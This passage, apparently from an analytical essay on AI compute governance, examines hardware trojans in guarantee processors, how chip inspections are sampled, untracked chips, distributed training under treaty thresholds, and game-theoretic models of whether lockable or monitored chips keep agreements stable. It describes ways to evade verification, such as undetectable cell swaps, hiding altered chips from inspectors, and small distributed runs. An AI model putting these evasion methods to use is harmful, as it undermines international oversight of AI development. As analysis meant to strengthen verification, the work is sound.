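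Dorschel and colleagues then used these pairs to attack Ibex, a small open processor that OpenTitan also uses. In a 28 nm layout, they had to swap only two cells to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered chip, and a test that tried a forbidden operation would expose such a crude change. A version that stayed dormant until it received a signal would need more cells. Still, a similar swap in the circuit that reports whether a signature is valid could make a guarantee processor accept any ruleset.

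Designers can avoid the cells that look alike without using much more space or losing much speed. This protects against someone who swaps standard cells but not against a factory that is free to change anything. Such a factory could alter the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing the visible layout. Some microscopes can detect that, but imaging a whole chip with them would be expensive.

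Leaving an attacker no room to add circuits doesn't fully work either. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers tried to secure 7 nm chip layouts against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the guarantee logic on field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers configure after manufacture. The regular structure of these chips may make them easier to compare with a design. Operators can also load the same logic in different arrangements, so a manufacturer would not know in advance which circuits to corrupt.

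### How many chips to check

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If A has altered 1% of its chips, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. That chance is nearly the same whether A has 100,000 chips or ten million. The number of chips inspectors must image for a 95% chance is about three divided by the altered share, or 3,000 if A has altered one chip in a thousand.

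The figure of 95% assumes that a check never misses an altered chip. With 300 checks, the chances of finding at least one are:

| Share of chips altered | If every check is reliable | If each check has a 70% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 19% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 2% |

The last column uses the 28 nm detection rate from 2023 as a rough guide. It assumes that misses are random, so extra checks can make up for them. If A has swapped in cells that look identical to the originals, every check will miss the change, and a sample of 30,000 will be no better than a sample of 300.

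The sample must also come from all the chips, and B must choose which ones to check. Suppose A has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and keeps 900 of the altered ones in a building that B doesn't know about. Only 100 of the 99,100 chips that B can check are altered, so the chance that 300 checks find an altered chip falls from 95% to 26%. A factory can cause the same problem by altering only part of a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes such a scenario, in which taking a few chips apart doesn't show that the rest are unaltered.

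Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in a thousand at the factory, and imaging at least some of those. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance would be close to 100% for 10,000 altered devices, but only 0.1% for a single one. Sampling can therefore help enforce limits on large training runs, since a state would need thousands of altered devices to break them, but it is nearly useless against model theft, which may require only one altered device.

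Besides the sampling, each major bloc would have someone in the factory at all times. Chips would go to randomly chosen laboratories for testing, and then to randomly chosen customers. If one party had 1,000 altered chips in a production run of a million and bought 100,000 chips from that run, it would receive only about 100 of the altered ones.

### Parts made by rivals

B may never trust a processor from A's factories, whatever the images show. Aarne and Petrie suggest instead putting two guarantee processors in each device, one designed and made by each bloc to the same specification. The device would act only when their outputs matched and would otherwise lock down. A hidden flaw in A's processor would then be of little use to A unless B's had the same flaw. If each attestation also needed signatures from both processors, a secret copy of one key would not be enough to forge it. Other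 countries could rely on the device if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

Both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They imagine that duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

The larger drawback is that requiring two processors to agree lets each bloc stop the other's chips. A could build in a trigger that makes its processor produce wrong outputs on command, locking every device in B's data centres, and governments fear this kind of hidden off-switch. On chips that only prove what they have run, designers could avoid the problem by having a mismatch cancel the proof without stopping the chip.

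The blocs could also make enclosures for each other's chips. A would build the enclosures for B's chips and would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because A could hide a flaw in the licensing system that would let A restrict B's chips.

### Chips that nobody has declared

B can use these checks only on chips it knows about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

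If each of those million chips performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three days. The chips probably belong to many owners, so this is an upper limit on what one state could have hidden, not an estimate.

Outsiders may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one test, image-analysis software recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

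Whether these detection limits are good enough depends on the rule. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10²⁵ operations in about a month, but it would need ten times as long to exceed a cap of 10²⁶. The detection limits also assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

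A state could also avoid having any large site. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled runs of up to two years on clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty on superintelligence would leave unregistered:

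| Size of run (operations) | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The largest run would be very inefficient. Rahman estimates that its model would be only as good as one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The figure is also a long extrapolation, since the largest published run of this type used less than 1/200 of the computation. Thousands of secret sites would need many staff, any of whom might reveal them. The smallest run is much more worrying, because two sites with 32 chips between them could reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

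Rahman doubts that limiting or monitoring internet traffic would help, because the sites could disguise the little data they exchange. Tracking chips looks more promising, since distributed training needs more of them than training at a single large site. The run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 75,000 H100s, which a state would struggle to collect if every sale and transfer were registered. The run of 10²⁴ operations would still be easy to hide among a million missing chips.

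Registering new chips is relatively easy, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Owners could claim that working chips had failed, so Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

One proposal for chips already in use is a census based on their makers' records. Its proponents think it could reduce the amount of unaccounted-for computing power to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as gaming hardware. They concede that governments could press companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could conclusively rule out a secret government data centre.

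## Whether blocking or monitoring keeps an agreement stable

No agreement can make cheating impossible, because some states could hide chips and others might unlock them. An agreement can still last if every state expects cheating to leave it worse off. Aarne and Petrie used a small model of that choice to compare chips that block forbidden work with chips that only prove what they have run. Although both helped develop the idea of lockable chips, they concluded that an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable.

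### A model of two rivals

In the model, two equally strong powers have agreed to avoid dangerous AI development. While both comply, the balance of power stays roughly as it is, and each side values this outcome at 1. If one side cheats, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and both race to build the most powerful AI they can. The race has probability *P* of ending in a catastrophe that ruins both. Otherwise, one side wins a dominant position, which it values at *U*. Each side values losing the race at 0, the same as a catastrophe.

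Let *w* be the chance that the first side to cheat wins, provided there is no catastrophe. Cheating is then worth *U* × (1 − *P*) × *w* on average, and both sides keep the agreement when

*U*(1 − *P*)*w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use *U* = 1.5 and *P* = 0.1 as their main example. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put *U* between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. For *P*, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie expect the risk to be higher if states don't coordinate.

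With these values, cheating is worth 1.35 × *w*, so it pays only if *w* is above 0.74. A state would need odds of nearly three to one in its favour. The limit changes a lot with the other two numbers:

| Value of winning (*U*) | Limit on *w* if *P* = 10% | If *P* = 30% | If *P* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | No limit |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 83% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 56% |

Where the limit is below 50%, a state would rather race from an equal start than keep the agreement.

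Aarne and Petrie also give a condition for an agreement to be stable however likely a cheat is to win, but they misprint it as *P* > 1/*U*. Setting *w* to 1, its highest possible value, gives *U*(1 − *P*) < 1, which means *P* > 1 − 1/*U*. The two formulas agree only when *U* is 2. For *U* = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% rather than the printed 67%, so the agreement is safer than the printed formula implies. For *U* = 3, the correct threshold is 67% rather than the printed 33%. If *P* were then 40%, a state with a 90% chance of winning would value cheating at 1.62 and should cheat, even though the agreement meets the printed condition. The mistake doesn't affect the limit of 0.74.

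### How a lock can reward the first to break it

The choice between blocking and monitoring affects *w*. If chips only report what they run, the other side can respond to a breach at once. Suppose state B discovers that state A is training a forbidden model. B's chips don't block forbidden training, so B can start its own run the same day, and A's head start is only as long as B took to notice. Aarne and Petrie expect this to keep *w* close to 0.5. If *w* is 0.55, cheating is worth 0.74 and A has no reason to cheat.

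If the chips enforce the limit, A must first defeat the lock. A might spend two years secretly searching for a flaw and find one that frees all its chips. B's chips would still enforce the limit, and B couldn't lift it alone because a new ruleset would also need A's signature. B might need months to find a flaw of its own, and until then only A could train the largest models. If this raises *w* to 0.8, cheating is worth 1.08 and A gains by it.

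The danger is greatest if the flaw is in the firmware, because A could then unlock all its chips very quickly. If A has to open each chip by hand, it gains computing power slowly and B has more time to notice.

B would be safer if it could lift the limit on its own chips in an emergency. But in a two-party agreement, A would need the same right, and either side could then leave whenever it liked. An agreement among three parties could let any two lift the limit on everyone's chips. Two honest parties could respond to a breach by the third, but any two could also end the agreement even if no one had breached it.

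*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to illustrate how much a slow response matters. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to pause AI development and pay for monitoring. Each side's payoff is 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a breach that the other doesn't answer, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. Inspectors need only a 32% chance of exposing a breach in time, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 give an expected payoff of about 2.5, the same as cooperating.

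"In time" means before the follower catches up with the paused leader. This would take 12 months at the start of the pause. But both sides keep acquiring chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. The shorter the time, the more monitoring the two sides need, until monitoring costs more than they gain by cooperating. Any delay before the leader can restart its own programme brings that date forward:

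| Time the leader needs to restart | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| One month | 14.8 |
| Two months | 10.9 |

Gan doesn't model locks, but a leader that had to unlock its chips before responding would face this kind of delay. A two-month delay would end the agreement eight months earlier. The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out any agreement. But the model supports Aarne and Petrie's point that a slow response makes cheating more attractive.

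### Attempts that fail

Aarne and Petrie's comparison leaves out the main benefit of a lock, which is that many attempts to break it will fail. The following extension of their model uses invented numbers and is only an illustration.

Suppose that breaking the lock gives A the same 0.8 chance of winning as before, so success is worth 1.08. If A fails, the other side finds out and imposes sanctions, which leaves A with 0.8 instead of the 1 it would have had by complying. With a chance of success *s*, an attempt is worth

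1.08*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*),

which is more than 1 only when *s* is above about 71%. A lock that states could break half the time would therefore still deter them.

This depends on somebody noticing the failed attempts. A state that experiments on its own chips in secret can wait until it is sure its method works. If a failed attempt wastes only the research and leaves the state with a payoff of 0.99, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 11%. A lock therefore deters much better if inspectors regularly check the chips, so even an agreement based on blocking needs some monitoring.

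| Case | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, *w* = 0.55 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Monitoring, but the breach pays off before rivals respond, *w* = 0.9 | 1.22 | No |
| Lock that A is certain to break, *w* = 0.8 | 1.08 | No |
| Lock that A has a 50% chance of breaking, failures noticed | 0.94 | Yes |
| Lock that A has a 50% chance of breaking, failures unnoticed | 1.04 | No |

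The strongest argument for blocking is the second row, a breach too fast to punish. Aarne and Petrie agree that locks would be more stable in that case, but in April 2025 they did not find such a breach particularly plausible if monitoring worked in nearly real time.

### Support and disagreement from other models

Researchers at RAND reached a similar condition with a separate model of the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. Restraint by both is stable when

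(*w* − 0.5) × (*A* − *B*) < *c*.

Here *w* is the chance that a country finishes first if it alone speeds up, *A* and *B* are the prizes for finishing first and second, and *c* is the harm that a riskier AI does to both countries. If speeding up alone raises a country's chance to 55%, restraint is stable when the shared harm is more than 5% of the gap between the prizes. At 80%, the harm must be more than 30% of the gap. The countries can still race in either case, because each will speed up if it expects the other to. In a repeated version of the model, the threat of future punishment could also sustain restraint, but only if the countries could detect a breach.

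Abraham and colleagues give the loser a positive payoff, because it can adopt the winner's technology. Aarne and Petrie set this payoff to zero but admit that this is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the limit on *w* falls from 0.74 to 0.61. Monitoring that keeps *w* at 0.55 is still barely enough.

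Several researchers argue that greater danger makes cooperation easier. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) treats the AI race as a problem of trust. It suggests that states would hardly need to enforce a treaty once their leaders understood the risk, and that verification would mainly help them trust each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

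*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result. In a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that waits can expect to survive. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, so the expected damage has no effect on the decision to deploy a dangerous system. Aarne and Petrie assume instead that the risk disappears if both sides wait. The danger can therefore restrain a state only if it believes its rival is waiting too, and either monitoring or locks could give it reason to believe that.

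Gan finds that high risk can also undermine an agreement by making the victim of a breach unwilling to respond by racing, whereas Aarne and Petrie assume that the victim will always race. In one of Gan's scenarios, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from breaching the agreement. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk, and after six months the leader's threat to race becomes believable. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

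When Gan reduces the risk of a race to 28%, the leader's threat is credible from the start, but the two sides gain so little from cooperating that their gains cover the cost of monitoring for no more than a few days. Monitoring works only if the danger is great enough to justify the cost of monitoring but not so great that the victim would be afraid to respond. A lock can stop a breach even if nobody is willing to retaliate, an advantage that neither model includes.

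### When an agreement collapses

A monitoring agreement leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, all of which they could immediately use for forbidden work if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie call this reserve a "compute overhang" and warn that it could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race. They expect locked chips to make a sudden collapse less likely.

They also point out that a more dangerous collapse might discourage cheating. If the overhang raised *P* from 10% to 30%, the limit on *w* would rise from 0.74 to 0.95. But agreements can also collapse because of an accident, a change of government or an unrelated quarrel, and in those cases the extra danger only does harm. Suppose a monitoring agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing and the race that follows has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, for a total risk of 3%. A system of locks with a 20%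 chance of failing, followed by a race with a 10% risk, would carry a total risk of 2%, making it safer even though it is less stable.

The chance of collapse may be much higher than 10%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, a monitored pause between the United States and China. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the group itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

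States could avoid the overhang by dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for a breach. But its draft treaty lets states keep monitored chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Locks might provide some of the same delay while letting states keep the chips. How much delay they would provide is unknown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how long a state would need to build a secret data centre under different hardware controls.

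### False alarms

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement ends as soon as anyone detects a breach. Real evidence is often ambiguous, so the fast response that keeps a monitored agreement stable could also end an agreement that nobody had broken.

Suppose B receives a warning that A may have cheated. Under the main values, if the warning is true and B responds at once, B has a 45% chance of winning the race, worth 0.61. If B waits for better evidence, its chance falls to 20%, worth 0.27. If the warning is false and B waits, it keeps the full value of the agreement, 1. If it responds, it becomes the first to break the agreement, which is worth 0.74. B therefore does better by responding only if it thinks the warning is more than 43% likely to be true.

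Quick detection is not enough if most of the warnings are false. Gan excludes this problem by assuming that every reported breach is real, but accepts that false findings could make cooperation harder. A's lock gives B more time to investigate a warning, provided that B trusts the lock to hold in the meantime.

An agreement could also survive a real breach if the cheating state hadn't gained much. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this state could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. But rivals that discovered one secret data centre would wonder how many others there were.

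### Whether the leader would join

A state that is already ahead has a better chance of winning a race, so it has less reason to join an agreement. Aarne and Petrie write that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join if *U* and *P* have plausible values. It would not join with the values in their main example, because racing would be worth 1.08. For it to join, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 17%, instead of the 10% in that example.

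The other side could make up the 0.08 that the leader would lose from an agreement by offering trade, technology or a larger share of the permitted computing power. With a 20% chance of winning, it expects only 0.27 from a race, so it has much more than 0.08 to gain from an agreement.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the state behind in an AI race can be harder to persuade to pause than the leader. In their model, winning the race carries a 15% risk of losing control of AI. They consider a case in which the winner gains everything and the states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. By their formulas, two equal states will both keep a pause if each considers losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one state's lead gives it an 80% chance of winning, almost any fear of losing control will persuade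 it to match its rival's pause, but the rival won't pause unless it considers losing control at least 3.1 times as bad as winning is good.

The two results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about whether an agreement preserves the leader's advantage. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader is still likely to finish first after a pause, so it loses little by pausing. Aarne and Petrie assume that an agreement makes both sides roughly equal, which means the leader gives up its advantage. A leader should therefore prefer an agreement that preserves its lead, but such an agreement gives the follower more reason to cheat. The same effect appears in Gan's model. If the leader would gain 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the last month in which the agreement can hold falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

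The right to leave also affects whether states join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to want the option to withdraw because their view of AI's risks may change quickly. Finke assumes that no state can switch off another's chips and recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The draft treaty on superintelligence requires 12 months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment. The draft also mentions mutual kill switches and jointly approved licences as ways to make leaving even harder.

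A lock that opens only with every party's consent makes leaving very hard, which reassures the other parties but may discourage a state from joining. The parties could instead write the notice period into the ruleset, so that the limit on everyone's chips lifts four months after any party signs a notice to withdraw. Honest members could then leave, but not suddenly, and no one would remain bound by the limit after a rival had left. However, a state that had secretly broken its own lock could still exceed the limit during those four months while the others could not.

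### More than two powers

Adding states changes the value of winning as well as the number of possible cheats. A power with half the world's resources can at most double them. If five equal powers share the world and value resources in proportion to the amount they hold, *U* is 5 for each of them. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the limit on *w* is then 22%, barely above the 20% chance each would have in an equal race. Even very fast monitoring might not keep *w* that low. States that cared mainly about keeping what they had would be much easier to deter.

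Roussel and colleagues model only two players, but they also expect that adding more would leave less room for a stable pause. An agreement between the two leading powers might still work at first, because few others could compete with them. According to an estimate in the draft treaty, a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

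Better methods make this problem worse over time. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. More countries and companies can then afford a forbidden run. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size of run at which a control stops being effective.

If an outsider began to catch up, the members of a monitoring agreement could lift their own limits immediately. Members with locked chips would first have to agree on a new ruleset, and any member with a veto could block it.
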